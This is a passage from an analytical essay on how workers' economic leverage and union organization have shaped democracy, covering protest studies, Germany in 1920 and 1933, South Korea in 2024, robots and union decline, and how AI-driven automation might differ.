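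Labban (2013), in *Book Review*, praises the research in Mitchell's book but criticizes its remedy. Mitchell hopes that ordinary citizens can make politics more democratic by joining debates about nature, technology and expertise. Labban replies that this is just carbon democracy in another form. The remedy also leaves a gap in Mitchell's account of power, because citizens in a public debate usually can't penalize people who disagree with them, as miners could.

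Mitchell's account is most convincing about why some workers had so much leverage. It is weaker as an explanation of why countries became democracies.

### Workers' protests across 150 countries

A larger comparison, *Who Revolts?* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019), gives workers an important role, though not necessarily because of strikes. It covers mass movements against governments around the world from 1900 to 2006, recording which social group dominated each movement and whether democracy followed. It also compares these cases with situations in which there was no mass movement.

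Movements dominated by industrial workers brought democracy more often than any other kind, and this held when the researchers tested other explanations. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. The link was stronger in urban societies and in more recent decades. Dahlum and colleagues' *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019) adds that peasant-led movements rarely brought democratic reforms.

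Peasants are a useful comparison with industrial workers because they were often very numerous, but governments did not always need their work. Norad's *Pillars of protest*, a research review from Norway's development agency, notes that many farmed mainly to feed themselves and so mattered little to the regime. This supports the view that numbers achieve little without economic leverage. But peasants also lived far apart, and their movements were usually violent. Only 25 percent of the movements led by peasants were nonviolent, compared with about 69 percent of those that industrial workers dominated. Students also have little economic leverage, yet Norad cites research finding that their movements succeed more often than others, apparently because they are less violent.

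Dahlum and colleagues also credit workers' success to unions, international labor networks and social democratic parties, so their comparison does not separate the effect of leverage from that of organization. Butcher, Gray and Liesel Mitchell's *Striking it Free?* (2017) comes a little closer to separating them. They found that nonviolent campaigns were more likely to succeed, and more likely to lead to democracy, when national trade unions took part. Larger campaigns were also more likely to succeed in the short term, but size did not predict democracy afterwards. The researchers expected unions to help because the state partly depends on the networks unions belong to, and because a national organization with strong local branches is hard to break up.

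The uprisings of 2011 illustrate the second reason. Tunisian unions could coordinate protests on successive days, in different places and industries. Egyptian activists, who had less organization behind them, relied on large crowds gathering after Friday prayers. Norad cites this as a major reason why mass protest was more successful in Tunisia. (Tunisia's elected president later dismantled much of the democracy that followed.)

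More recent research gives reason for caution about all these findings. In *Only a Moment in Time?*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) studied mass mobilization of every kind from 1900 to 2019. They found that it made a transition to democracy more likely only between the early 1980s and the mid-2010s, with no detectable effect before or after. Worker-led movements may have done better than average in other periods, but the study did not test them separately. Governments still needed most people's work in the late 2010s, so the recent decline in mobilization's effect must have some other cause. Some scholars suspect that new technology has helped governments remove opposition leaders without provoking larger protests.

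### Germany in 1920 and 1933

German unions helped defeat one attack on democracy but offered almost no resistance to another 13 years later. On March 13, 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor, and the elected government fled. Carl Legien, who led the largest union federation, called a general strike, and around 12 million people stopped work. Berlin lost its trains and most of its electricity. Senior civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. The coup collapsed after four days.

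The unions continued the strike for several more days to press demands of their own, including a say in forming the next government and punishment for the rebels. The government agreed to most of these demands but carried out few of them. The strike was much more effective at stopping the rebels from governing than at making the elected government change its policies.

When Adolf Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, about six million Germans were registered as unemployed. More than two-fifths of union members had no job, and the main union federation had lost about half the members it had in 1920. The Communists called for a general strike, but the federation's leader, Theodor Leipart, argued that it was time to organize, not to demonstrate. In the following weeks, the federation distanced itself from the Social Democratic Party, its long-standing ally, and offered to work with the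 new state. It also encouraged members to join the Nazi government's May Day celebrations. On May 2, Nazi paramilitaries occupied the union offices and arrested the leaders.

Mass unemployment gave the unions good reason to think a strike would fail. Millions of people needed work, and the strikers would have had little money to live on. But other conditions had also changed since 1920, when the strikers were defending an elected government whose own officials were resisting the coup. In 1933, President Paul von Hindenburg had appointed Hitler legally, and the Nazis soon controlled the police in most of the country. Social Democrats and Communists also treated each other as enemies.

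Lost leverage was therefore probably an important cause, but the two cases cannot show how important. They provide clearer evidence about the role of organization. The federation still had several million members, buildings, funds and staff, and its leaders gave up the chance to resist partly to save the organization.

### South Korea in 2024

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. The military's first decree banned political activity and strikes. Members of the National Assembly got past soldiers with help from staff and protesters. About two and a half hours after Yoon's announcement, they voted unanimously to end martial law, and he complied before dawn.

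That morning, the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions called a general strike to last until Yoon left office. The federation had just over a million members, about one in twenty South Korean employees. Workers at Hyundai Motor and some other companies stopped work for a few hours over the following days, but most of the economy kept running. The federation also helped organize the mass demonstrations outside the Assembly. The Assembly voted to impeach Yoon on December 14, after a first attempt had failed a week earlier, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

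The federation mainly contributed organization. It could reach a million people within hours and bring experienced organizers to protests that included many non-union members. It also had help from a parliament that could still meet and a court that could remove the president, which the German unions lacked in 1933. The strike did not end martial law, since the Assembly had already done so, and it was too small to force Yoon out through economic damage. But the economy still needed Korean workers, so a longer general strike remained a possible threat.

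### Fewer strikes

Large strikes have become much rarer in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 470 stoppages involving at least 1,000 workers in 1952, five in 2009 and 31 in 2024. Strike activity has also fallen in most other OECD countries since the 1970s. Britain lost 29.5 million working days to labor disputes in 1979 and only 273,000 in 2018, although the figure rose to about 2.5 million in 2022.

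These numbers do not measure leverage directly, since a strong union may win just by threatening to strike and a very weak one may not dare to strike. In a comparison of 16 West European countries since 1980, political strikes were most likely where about 35 to 40 percent of employees belonged to unions, and less likely where membership was lower or higher. But in the United States, union membership fell along with the number of strikes, so growing union strength is unlikely to explain the decline in strikes.

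Some workers can still do great damage by striking. On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association walked out at ports from Maine to Texas, demanding higher pay and protection from automation. Many importers had prepared by ordering goods early or sending them through West Coast ports, but these measures could not make up for the closed ports for long.

The strike also came five weeks before a presidential election. Joe Biden could have asked a court to suspend it for 80 days, but declined and pressed the employers to improve their offer. After three days, the two sides agreed on a 62 percent raise over six years, and the dockworkers went back to work while talks about automation continued. In December, President-elect Donald Trump publicly sided with the union on automation.

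The union and the employers reached a full agreement in January 2025, a week before the extended contract was due to run out, and members approved it in February. It keeps a ban on fully automated equipment until 2030. Employers may bring in partly automated machines but must provide jobs for dockworkers alongside them. The dockworkers were able to slow down their own replacement because ports still needed them. The agreement protects only dockworkers, and they will have to bargain again when it expires, with whatever leverage they still have.

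## Whether automation caused union decline, and how AI would differ

Union decline is a close precedent for what AI could do to citizens in general if unions shrank because their members lost their jobs to machines, and a looser one if they shrank mainly for other reasons. Most research on this looks at industrial robots, such as the programmable arms that weld car bodies, because an industry federation counts them by country and industry.

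Robots came too late to have started the decline. Manufacturers began making them in large numbers only in the 1980s, according to *Unions and robots* (Balcázar, 2022). By 1980, more than half of the fall to date in American private-sector union density had already happened, so studies of robots can explain only the later part. The timing does not rule out automation in general as a cause, because older machines had also replaced workers, for instance in coal mining and cargo handling.

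### Jobs that moved out of unionized industries

Most European countries publish only national figures for union density, which makes it hard to compare places with many robots and places with few. Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025), in *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, estimated density for regions and industries in 15 West European countries from 2002 to 2018. They used a large survey to predict the probability of union membership for each type of person, such as a female doctor in her 30s with a master's degree in the Paris region. They then used census data to count how many people of each type lived in a region. If half of a region's workers had a 40 percent chance of being members and half had a 10 percent chance, the estimate would be 25 percent. The regional estimates closely matched independent figures for Norway, Finland and the United Kingdom.

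A region counted as exposed to robots if, before robots spread, it had specialized in industries that later installed many of them. But strong unions might lead companies to buy robots. To reduce this problem, Agnolin and colleagues based their main estimate on the part of robot adoption they could predict from advances in computing and how replaceable each industry's workers were.

They found that a typical (one standard deviation) increase in exposure, equal to 17 robots per 100,000 workers, lowered a region's union density by 34.4 percent of a standard deviation. That standard deviation is small because the calculation first removes lasting differences between regions and anything that affected a whole country in a given year, so the effect is only about 0.18 percentage points. Average density in these countries fell by about twice as much every year. Because the study compares regions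 within the same country, it cannot measure how much of each country's overall decline robots caused.

The effect came from jobs moving between industries. Industries that installed many robots, such as car manufacturing, tended to have more union members to begin with, and their share of employment shrank as jobs shifted to industries where unions were weaker. *Robots, restructuring, and union retreat*, the researchers' own summary for IZA World of Labor, gives retail, hospitality and personal care as examples. Firms in these industries are often small and workers come and go, so a union has to keep recruiting just to stay the same size.

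Within the industries that adopted robots, Agnolin and colleagues found no clear drop in union density. They suggest this is because companies mostly hired fewer people instead of firing existing staff, and long-serving workers are more likely to be members than new recruits. This evidence is weaker, however, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about one percentage point for a typical increase in robots. The main version of the method also assumes that membership followed the same trend in every industry in a country, which makes a drop in one industry hard to detect, though the results were similar when the researchers let the trends differ between sectors.

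If unions declined because jobs moved between industries, workers lost their unions, but employers still need their labor. For example, someone who would once have joined the union at a car plant might now drive a delivery van.

### Robots and votes in Congress

Balcázar measured unions' political influence in US congressional districts from 2004 to 2014 by how often each member of the House of Representatives voted the way the AFL-CIO wanted. In 2005, for example, the federation opposed a bill that cut funding for job training. To isolate the effect of technology, Balcázar used robot adoption in five European countries to predict which American districts would face pressure to automate.

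One more robot per thousand workers made a representative about 1.2 percentage points less likely to vote with the AFL-CIO, or 1.8 points less likely when Balcázar also accounted for earlier bargaining and strikes. The same increase in robots reduced the number of union members in a district by 2.6 percent, or about 700 people, and the share of workers in unions by 0.07 percentage points. Balcázar notes that this last figure is too low because there was no good count of workers in each district, so the calculation divides by a number larger than the actual workforce. Robots had no detectable effect on strikes or on unions of government employees.

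Unlike Agnolin and colleagues, Balcázar argues that robots weakened unions by giving skilled workers less reason to join. Unions tend to narrow the pay gap between skilled and less skilled workers, so when robots make skilled workers more productive, those workers can earn more without a union. Consistent with this, robots reduced the unionization rate more in districts where the workforce had become more educated. The effect on votes also remained after Balcázar statistically removed the part that ran through lost jobs, but not after removing the part that ran through union membership. On this account, unions lost support among people whose work had become more valuable. Writers on AI fear nearly the opposite, that people's work will lose its value.

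The membership figures come from annual reports that unions file with the Department of Labor, which are a poor guide to where members live. Ahlquist and Thai (2026), in *How Low Can You Go?*, compared these reports with estimates based on a government survey. The reports and estimates agreed well for whole states, but the correlation fell by more than half for congressional districts and counties. Many unions report all their members at one office address. New York State United Teachers reports roughly 698,000 members, and the county around Albany, where it files, appears to have more than twice as many union members as workers.

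Ahlquist and Thai showed how much this problem can matter by estimating the effect of Chinese imports on local union density, though they did not redo the robot study. For 2007 to 2014, the survey-based estimate was positive and the estimates from union reports were slightly negative, but none was clearly different from zero. Balcázar's finding about votes in Congress does not rely on union reports, so it is more reliable than the finding about membership. The claim that the loss of union members explains the change in votes depends on both findings.

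### A study that found no effect

*Blame the Robots?* (Haapanala, Parolin and Marx, 2022) used many of the same survey data but reached the opposite conclusion for 18 European countries and the United States. It measured automation by the number of robots per thousand workers in each country and by how routine each occupation's tasks were. It found that neither measure had a statistically significant effect on union membership between 2002 and 2018 after accounting for people's age, education and industry.

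The two European studies' estimates for robots are closer than their conclusions suggest. Haapanala and colleagues estimate that one more robot per thousand workers is associated with a 1.1 percentage point fall in union membership, but their margin of error ranges from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 1. The main estimate by Agnolin and colleagues is also roughly one point per robot per thousand workers, although they count robots added over three years, while Haapanala and colleagues count all robots in use. The countries in the second study went from an average of 0.9 robots per thousand workers to 2.5. Taken at face value, that increase would explain less than 2 points of a typical 5-to-10-point fall in membership.

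They do disagree about the jobs that workers moved into. Haapanala and colleagues found that people in routine occupations, such as machine operators, were on average less likely to be union members than people in other occupations. Teachers and health professionals were among the most likely. The researchers also calculated that in most countries, membership in 2018 would have been even lower if the workforce had kept its 2002 mix of ages, education, occupations and industries. The shift away from routine factory work therefore seems to have slowed the decline, though this result also reflects changes in age and education.

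Both findings can be true, because union membership varies widely among service jobs. Compared with similar people in manufacturing, employees in private services were about 8 percentage points less likely to be union members, while those in education and research were about 12 points more likely. When a region loses factory jobs, union membership therefore falls if warehouse jobs replace them but may rise if the new jobs are in schools.

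In *Machines Against Workers?*, Becher and Stegmueller found that the effect varied significantly across 722 regional labor markets in the United States, a difference that an average can hide. They argue that the effect depends partly on how workers and employers bargain.

Strong unions can also lead firms to automate. Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, found that countries with more labor-friendly institutions invested more in robots, especially in industries where firms commit a lot of money they cannot get back. Unions have more leverage in such industries because firms cannot easily leave, and that leverage gives firms more reason to automate to avoid strikes. In line with this, *Robots and Unions* (2022) found that industrial jobs for young and less-educated workers declined more in countries with stronger unions. Some workers may therefore have lost jobs to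 machines partly because they had leverage.

A rough calculation suggests that robots directly caused less than a tenth of the fall in American union density between 1993 and 2007. *More than programming?* (2023) reports an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that robots eliminated around half a million American jobs over those years, while union density fell from 15.8 to 12.1 percent. Even if union members had held all of those jobs, which is far more than is likely, restoring them would raise density in 2007 to only about 12.4 percent. Robots may have done more damage indirectly, by making threats to replace workers more believable.

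### Law, employers and trade

Germany, Finland and the United States all have many industrial robots but very different levels of union membership, which is why Haapanala and colleagues chose them for case studies. They attribute the contrast to bargaining institutions and to the balance of power between managers and workers. Strong unions can negotiate how a company introduces robots, which gives people a reason to join, while membership looks less useful where unions are weak and managers decide alone. Finland, Sweden and Denmark, where unions help run unemployment insurance, had the highest membership in 2002 and some of the smallest relative declines afterwards.

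American law and policy became less friendly to unions. More states adopted right-to-work laws, and in 1981 President Ronald Reagan fired air traffic controllers who were striking illegally and had defied a court order. Their union soon collapsed. The country still needed air traffic controllers, so the government trained new ones.

Competition gave employers a stronger reason to resist unions. By Balcázar's account, Japanese carmakers, which used more robots, increased their share of the American market from 11 percent in 1978 to 21 percent in 1980. American companies responded by laying off workers and automating their own plants. They could also move production to states where unions were weaker. Unions mostly accepted the new machines and agreed to lower pay and benefits to keep plants open, and these concessions helped pay for more robots. Membership then brought workers less, so fewer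 had reason to join. Trade, automation and employer resistance all played a part in this account, and probably no one could say precisely how much each contributed.

Trade also had mixed local effects on unions. Agnolin and colleagues cite a study by Ahlquist and Downey, who found that competition from China slightly reduced union membership in American manufacturing but increased it in other sectors, such as health care and education. As with robots, the effect on unions depended on where people found new work.

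Government employees kept most of their union membership while private-sector membership collapsed. Automation, offshoring and import competition could explain this difference equally well. Robots rarely replaced teachers or police officers, and a city cannot move its schools abroad and does not compete with imports. Robots probably contributed to the decline after 1980, but the evidence does not show that they were its main cause.

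### Work stayed necessary

Union decline is a limited precedent for AI, mainly because employers needed workers as much as ever while unions declined. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' union membership figures imply that the number of employees in the United States grew from about 88 million in 1983 to 147 million in 2025. About four in five Americans aged 25 to 54 had a job in 2025, a larger share than in the early 1980s. Men in this age group are less likely to work than they were in the 1950s, but women's employment has risen by more than men's has fallen.

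Some places did lose jobs to robots. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) summarizes two of the best-known studies. In the United States, employment and wages fell in areas more exposed to robots. In Germany, local employment did not fall overall, because new jobs in business services offset the factory jobs lost. Both economies still needed people to work.

In the United States, the labor share, the part of national income that goes to pay and benefits, fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). This could be an early sign that production depends less on people, but pay can rise even when the labor share falls. If output grows from 100 to 150 while the labor share falls from 68 to 58 percent, workers' total pay rises from 68 to 87. The paper estimates that more automation would raise average American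 wages while lowering the labor share further.

Weaker unions may also have caused some of the fall in workers' share of income. Agnolin and colleagues cite research by Tali Kristal, who found that computers reduced American workers' share partly by weakening unions. More than half of the fall in private-sector union density happened before 1987. A loss of bargaining power could therefore have lowered workers' share even if employers needed their work as much as before.

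In the p × d × Y formula, the chance that workers act together (p) fell as unions declined. The damage they could do (d) fell for some groups, such as welders whom robots could replace, but stayed high for the workforce as a whole. If most Americans had stopped work in 2025, most production would have stopped too. The decline of unions is therefore evidence about people who lost influence while the economy still needed them, not about what happens when d falls for almost everyone.

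### How AI would differ

The half a million jobs lost to robots amounted to less than half a percent of American employment in 2007. If AI eliminated a tenth of today's jobs, almost 15 million people would lose their jobs, about 30 times as many. That would be a severe shock, but employers would still need people to do the other nine-tenths. The argument about AI and citizens' influence requires a much larger change, in which AI also does most of the new work that people might move into.

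AI had not caused job losses on that scale by 2025, since total employment had not fallen, although gains elsewhere could have offset losses in particular occupations. Predictions about who is most at risk are not much help yet. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) compared current models of which occupations and industries are vulnerable and found that their forecasts differ widely. It suggests that AI may affect nonroutine jobs in particular, whereas earlier automation mostly replaced routine work.

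This difference matters for unions because many of their remaining members, such as teachers and health professionals, do nonroutine work that industrial robots largely could not do. If AI replaced many of them, unions would lose members where they are still strong. If it mainly replaced programmers and financial analysts, few of whom belong to unions in the United States, union density could stay the same or even rise while many people lost their economic leverage and had no organization to speak for them.

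AI could weaken unions without replacing anyone. In *When Technology Manages*, Agnolin and Gonzalez Rostani consider how AI monitors and assists workers, as well as how it displaces them. Monitoring could take away the kind of independence coal miners had when they worked out of their supervisors' sight. But Agnolin and Gonzalez Rostani expect that workers with secure jobs may still mobilize.

Existing protections against automation may depend on employers' need for workers. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (2025) found that when German plants introduced robots, workers were less likely to lose their jobs if the plant had a works council, an elected body that represents employees. One reason was that experienced workers are expensive to replace when few other people are looking for work. Equitable Growth's *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism* reports a study that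 found union members were better protected against potential threats from AI than other workers. If AI reduced the demand for labor everywhere, experienced workers would be easier to replace, and this protection would probably weaken.

Union density fell slowly, by less than half a percentage point a year in the West European countries that Agnolin and colleagues studied. Companies had to buy and install each robot, and many reduced their workforce by not replacing people who left. AI software can spread faster because companies can use it on computers they already have, although they may need years to reorganize their work. Faster change would leave people less time to retrain and unions less time to recruit in growing industries. It might also provoke more resistance, because dismissing a thousand people at once creates a large group with a shared complaint, while a hiring freeze takes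 no particular person's job. Haapanala and colleagues note that fear of automation can make people more likely to join a union.

AI also differs from earlier automation in who owns it. A carmaker generally owned the robots that replaced its welders, and the welders could look for work at thousands of other firms. Many companies that use AI rent it from a few suppliers. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* finds that the cost of training and running AI has concentrated capital and given technology companies a stronger interest in regulatory capture, meaning control over the agencies that regulate them. The rich opponents of American unions were spread across many industries and did not all depend on the same few suppliers.

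Finally, industrial robots did not replace government workers. Governments still needed police officers, tax inspectors and clerks while unions declined, and these people could refuse orders, as German civil servants did in 1920. AI could do much of the paperwork in a tax or benefits office long before it could make an arrest, so a government might need far fewer clerks while still depending on its police.

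## How workplace bargaining built political organizations

Even strong unions rarely strike, and they do most of their political work between strikes. That work relies on a list of workers, a steady income and paid staff, all of which a contract helps to provide. When American states rewrote their laws on dues and bargaining, they made unions stronger or weaker without changing how much employers needed the workers, so these changes offer some of the best evidence on what organization contributes by itself.

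### From a contract to a campaign

When an American employer recognizes a union, the union gains the right to bargain for everyone in a defined group of employees, including those who never join. According to the Shanker Institute's *The Civic Power Of Unions And The Anti-Union Political Agenda*, labor law also requires the employer to give the union the names and contact details of everyone in the group. The institute has close ties to the American Federation of Teachers. Political campaigns work hard to compile lists like this, and a union can reach the people on its list at work.

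The next step is money. Unions usually charge a small share of pay, and under many contracts the employer takes the dues out of each paycheck and passes them on. A member who agrees once then keeps paying without another decision. Marty Manley, a former union organizer and assistant US secretary of labor, estimates the total for private-sector unions in an essay for American Compass, a conservative think tank:

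6 million members × $65,000 average pay × 1.5% dues = $5.85 billion a year

That is $975 per person. The total is probably too high, because the six million include people in right-to-work states who pay nothing even though unions represent them. In the main text of the essay, Manley puts the total at roughly $5 billion.

A steady income pays for staff, and some employers cover part of that cost. In *When Government Subsidizes Its Own*, Flavin and Hartney (2015) report that where states require school districts to bargain with teachers' unions, many contracts give the union unlimited use of the district's internal mail. Many also make the district pay some of the local president's salary so that the president can concentrate on union business, which Flavin and Hartney compare to paying for a full-time political activist. Unions could also use school buildings and supplies, according to Baylor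 University's *Changing Labor Laws May Weaken Public Employees’ Clout* (2015).

The Shanker Institute considers this exaggerated. Internal mail mostly meant pigeonholes for meeting notices, and districts generally did not allow political recruitment through it. The Institute argues that teachers enter politics because a colleague asks them to, ideally in person at work. But someone needs time to organize those conversations and has to know whom to approach, so the paid president and the list probably help even if the mail does not.

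Union meetings also give people political experience. Agnolin and colleagues note that serving as a union officer is often a step toward public office. A local officer has already won an election among coworkers, chaired meetings and bargained with wealthier people. Large workplaces tend to have more union members, so a big factory or hospital can produce many such officers.

By the time of an election, the union has a list of people to ask and experienced members who can ask them. The Shanker Institute writes that unions pay for election campaigns with voluntary donations from members, not dues. Dues still support the organization that collects those donations.

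### Why workers might not pay

A negotiated raise goes to everyone the contract covers, whether or not they helped pay for the union. Unions therefore face a free-rider problem. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people in large groups have little selfish reason to contribute to a benefit they would get anyway, even when they would all be better off if everyone contributed.

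Suppose 1,000 people at a company earn $50,000 each and pay 1.5 percent in dues, or $750 a year. Their union wins a raise worth $2,500 to each of them, which leaves everyone $1,750 better off. If the raise is proportional to the union's budget, one person's dues add only a thousandth of it, or $2.50, to each person's pay. A worker who stops paying therefore saves $750 and loses $2.50. With these numbers, paying is in a worker's own financial interest only in a group of three people or fewer. But if all 1,000 stop, nobody gets the raise.

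Political gains are even harder to fund in this way. The contract in this example benefits 1,000 people, while a higher minimum wage could benefit millions, most of whom have no contact with the unions that lobbied for it. Olson concluded that large groups usually get their lobbying power as a by-product of organizations that people join for other reasons. On this view, unions could fund political work because they had already solved the free-rider problem at work.

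One solution is to offer benefits only to members. *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson 2018) describes a union of grocery workers, many of them young, that offers discounts on cell phones and help with college tuition. In countries with a Ghent system, unemployment insurance serves the same purpose on a much larger scale.

Social pressure helps too, since people may not want their coworkers to know that they let others pay. A union local in Necedah, Wisconsin, prepared for its first contract under the state's right-to-work law with months of meetings, T-shirt days, marches through the shop and protests involving Legos. Its leaders wanted all the workers to see what the union did before they could stop paying for it. Many participants had never been to a rally.

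The third solution is a compulsory fee, which the law allows in many states. A union and an employer can agree that everyone their contract covers must pay it, even people who do not join the union. The fee covers bargaining. The Supreme Court long barred government employees' unions from charging nonmembers for politics, and in *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018) it ended compulsory fees for government employees. Private-sector unions can still negotiate these fees, except in states with right-to-work laws.

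### Right-to-work laws

Congress explicitly allowed states to pass right-to-work laws in 1947. Supporters argue that nobody should have to fund an organization they oppose. Some were also concerned about unions' influence on elections. Senator Wilbert Lee O'Daniel of Texas complained at the time that compulsory membership gave union leaders hundreds of millions of dollars to use against their opponents in Congress.

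These laws leave in place a union's duty to represent people who pay nothing, so even a modest loss of revenue is hard to absorb. The union in the example above collects $750,000 a year. Suppose it spends $600,000 on bargaining, grievances and its office, and the remaining $150,000 on recruitment and politics. If a fifth of the workers stop paying, it loses $150,000, as much as its entire budget for recruitment and politics, but still has 1,000 people to represent. It then has to cut its services or put its remaining effort into persuading people to pay.

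Feigenbaum and colleagues found signs of this in Michigan, which passed its law in 2012. Over the next few years, the combined revenue of eight large unions fell almost 10 percent from its 2011 level. AFSCME, which mainly represents government employees, lost 40 percent of its revenue. Seven of the eight unions spent less on politics. In Indiana, the head of the state AFL-CIO told the researchers that unions were putting more money into individual conversations with members, which were "not necessarily political."

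A loss of 10 percent is far smaller than Olson's logic would predict. Some workers were still under older contracts at first, but many others seem to have kept paying when they no longer had to. Loyalty, habit and pressure from coworkers apparently matter a lot.

Feigenbaum and colleagues measured the effect of right-to-work laws on elections by comparing neighboring counties on opposite sides of state borders from 1980 to 2016. For example, Indiana passed a right-to-work law in 2012 and Ohio had none during this period, so any new difference in voting between counties along their border might be due to the law. The paired counties had similar populations, and their votes had followed similar trends before the laws passed.

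After states passed right-to-work laws, the Democratic share of the presidential vote in their border counties fell by 3.5 percentage points compared with neighboring counties across the state line. Turnout fell by about 2 points, though given the margin of error, the drop could be anywhere from almost zero to 4 points. The estimates for Senate and governor's races also pointed to Democratic losses but were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

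Surveys suggest one reason. People who were not managers or professionals became 11 percentage points less likely to say that anyone had talked to them about registering or voting. Managers and professionals, many of whom cannot join a union, reported no clear change. Unions' share of state and local campaign contributions also fell, by as much as 3 percentage points. Fewer people from working-class jobs served in state legislatures, where they were already rare, at about 3 percent of members nationally in 2007. These results are less reliable than the border comparison because they compare whole states, as the data do not exist for counties.

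The 3.5-point drop is surprisingly large. If union members cast 15 percent of the votes, almost a quarter of them would have to switch from the Democrat to the Republican to account for the whole drop, which seems like too many. Unions may also influence their members' families and neighbors, and their donations can help candidates reach voters who have never met a union member. But some of the drop may have had other causes.

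Only seven states adopted a right-to-work law during these years, some of them soon after Republicans had taken full control of the state government. Such governments usually pass other laws that could hurt Democrats. When Feigenbaum and colleagues accounted for strict voter-identification laws, their results changed little. When they accounted for other bills promoted by a conservative network of state legislators, the fall in the Democratic vote remained, but the fall in turnout became smaller and much less certain. The evidence that weaker unions reduced the Democratic vote is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced turnout.

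### Teachers before and after bargaining laws

In 1957, two-thirds of American teachers told the National Education Association that teachers should take no part in politics beyond voting. Over the next few decades, most states passed laws requiring school districts to bargain with a union if teachers chose one. By 2015, according to Baylor University, teachers regularly made up the largest group of delegates at Democratic conventions.

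Flavin and Hartney tested whether the laws contributed to this change. They used election surveys from 1956 to 2004 to compare teachers' political activity before and after 34 states adopted bargaining laws. The surveys asked about five activities, such as working for a campaign, giving money and trying to influence how others voted. Teaching in a state with a bargaining law had a larger effect on a teacher's political activity than income, education or union membership did. After a law passed, teachers were also more likely to say that a group other than a party had asked them to take part, but other citizens were no more likely to say so. This fits the idea that the laws made it easier for unions to recruit teachers into politics.

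The data are limited, though, because the surveys reached only 1,000 to 2,000 people in each election year, probably including no more than a few dozen teachers. They also grouped public-school teachers with private-school teachers, whom the laws did not cover, so the effect may look smaller than it was.

The Shanker Institute adds that the gap in political activity between teachers and other people grew from 23 to 47 percentage points because teachers' activity rose by 14 points and everyone else's fell by 10. A 14-point rise is substantial at a time when other people were becoming less active.

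A more serious objection is that active teachers may have brought about the laws. New York City's teachers won an influential contract in 1963 after two strikes, and more teachers' strikes followed in the late 1960s. The Shanker Institute argues that legislators passed bargaining laws partly to calm this unrest, so the laws were both a cause and an effect of teachers' activism. Flavin and Hartney reject the idea that activism produced the laws. Their comparison can account for lasting differences between states, but it is less able to account for cases where teachers were already becoming more active just before their state's law passed.

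### Wisconsin's Act 10

In 1959, Wisconsin became the first state to give public employees the right to bargain collectively. Act 10, which Republican Governor Scott Walker signed in 2011, removed much of that right. Teachers' unions could no longer bargain over salary schedules, and school districts could no longer deduct dues from paychecks. Teachers also had to pay more toward their pensions and health insurance. Most police and firefighters were exempt.

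Unions also had to win an election every year with yes votes from a majority of everyone they represented, not just those who voted. A union representing 100 people would lose if 60 of them voted and 48 of those, or 80 percent, said yes.

Many unions lost these elections or gave up, but those that remained had strong support. *Democracy in the Workplace* (2021), a report from the Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty, a conservative law group, shows that the vote for keeping a union rose from about 68 percent in 2014 to more than 82 percent in 2018. Part of this rise probably came from weaker unions dropping out. Unions of public works and highway employees were more than twice as likely to lose as other unions. WPR's *Study* reports that 90 percent of eligible school employees in Madison voted in 2018, and 99 percent of the voters chose to keep their union. Some unions could still mobilize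 people after losing most of their bargaining rights, at least to defend the union itself.

In *The Political Consequences of Controversial Education Reform*, Biasi and Sandholtz (2025) measured Act 10's effects by comparing school districts where it had taken effect with districts where it had not. The law applied to a district only when its existing union contract expired, and contracts expired in different years. When Walker faced a recall election in June 2012, the law was in force in 134 of the districts they studied and not yet in force in 102. Voters in both groups had the same governor and had heard the same debate.

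Two to three years after a contract ended, union revenue per teacher had fallen by about 55 percent. That was a much bigger loss than in Michigan, probably because Wisconsin's unions had lost both automatic dues and much of their power to win raises. The unions made fewer donations in governor's races, where nearly all their donations had gone to Democrats, and individual teachers also gave less often to Democratic candidates. Walker's share of the vote rose by 1.4 percentage points on average, about a fifth of his winning margin. Biasi and Sandholtz found no effect on turnout, but their estimate was imprecise.

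Weaker unions may account for only part of Walker's gain. Act 10 let districts pay young teachers more, and math scores rose by about 0.15 standard deviations within four years. Walker gained most in districts with many inexperienced teachers, who tended to get raises, and in those with many children from poor families, whose scores rose most. But he also gained more where unions had previously given money to Democrats. Biasi and Sandholtz conclude that Walker gained both because the unions were weaker and because some voters benefited from the law.

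Voters may have been judging the governor for changing their schools, and the results for other offices favor this explanation. If Democrats had mainly lost the unions' help with campaigning, their candidates for president and Congress should have suffered too. Biasi and Sandholtz found no clear effect on those races, except possibly in the 2016 presidential election.

The method could also miss some of the damage to unions. A statewide union that loses dues from half its districts has less money to spend in all of them, and a comparison between districts does not capture losses they share. Unions were also richer to begin with in districts where the law took effect later, partly because some districts with strong unions had extended their old contracts. An estimate that ignored the extensions was about the same size but less certain.

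### The same workers with weaker unions

A Wisconsin teacher was as hard to replace in 2012 as in 2010, and right-to-work laws do not change what a welder can do. In the p × d × Y formula, the laws mainly lowered p, the chance that people act together, and barely changed d, the damage they could do by stopping work. Unions still lost money and contact with voters, and the party they supported probably lost votes. So people can lose political influence when their organizations weaken, even if the economy needs them as much as before.

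It is harder to tell which part of the organization mattered, because Act 10 changed dues, pay and bargaining rights all at once. The Economic Policy Institute's *The impact of changes in public-sector bargaining laws on districts’ spending* found that school districts' spending on teachers' pay and benefits fell by about 6 percent across Wisconsin and four other states that restricted bargaining in 2011 and 2012, compared with other states. A teacher who stopped paying dues may have stopped because payment was no longer automatic, or because the union could no longer win a raise. Right-to-work laws are a cleaner test because they leave the right to bargain in place, but a union with less money may also bargain less well.

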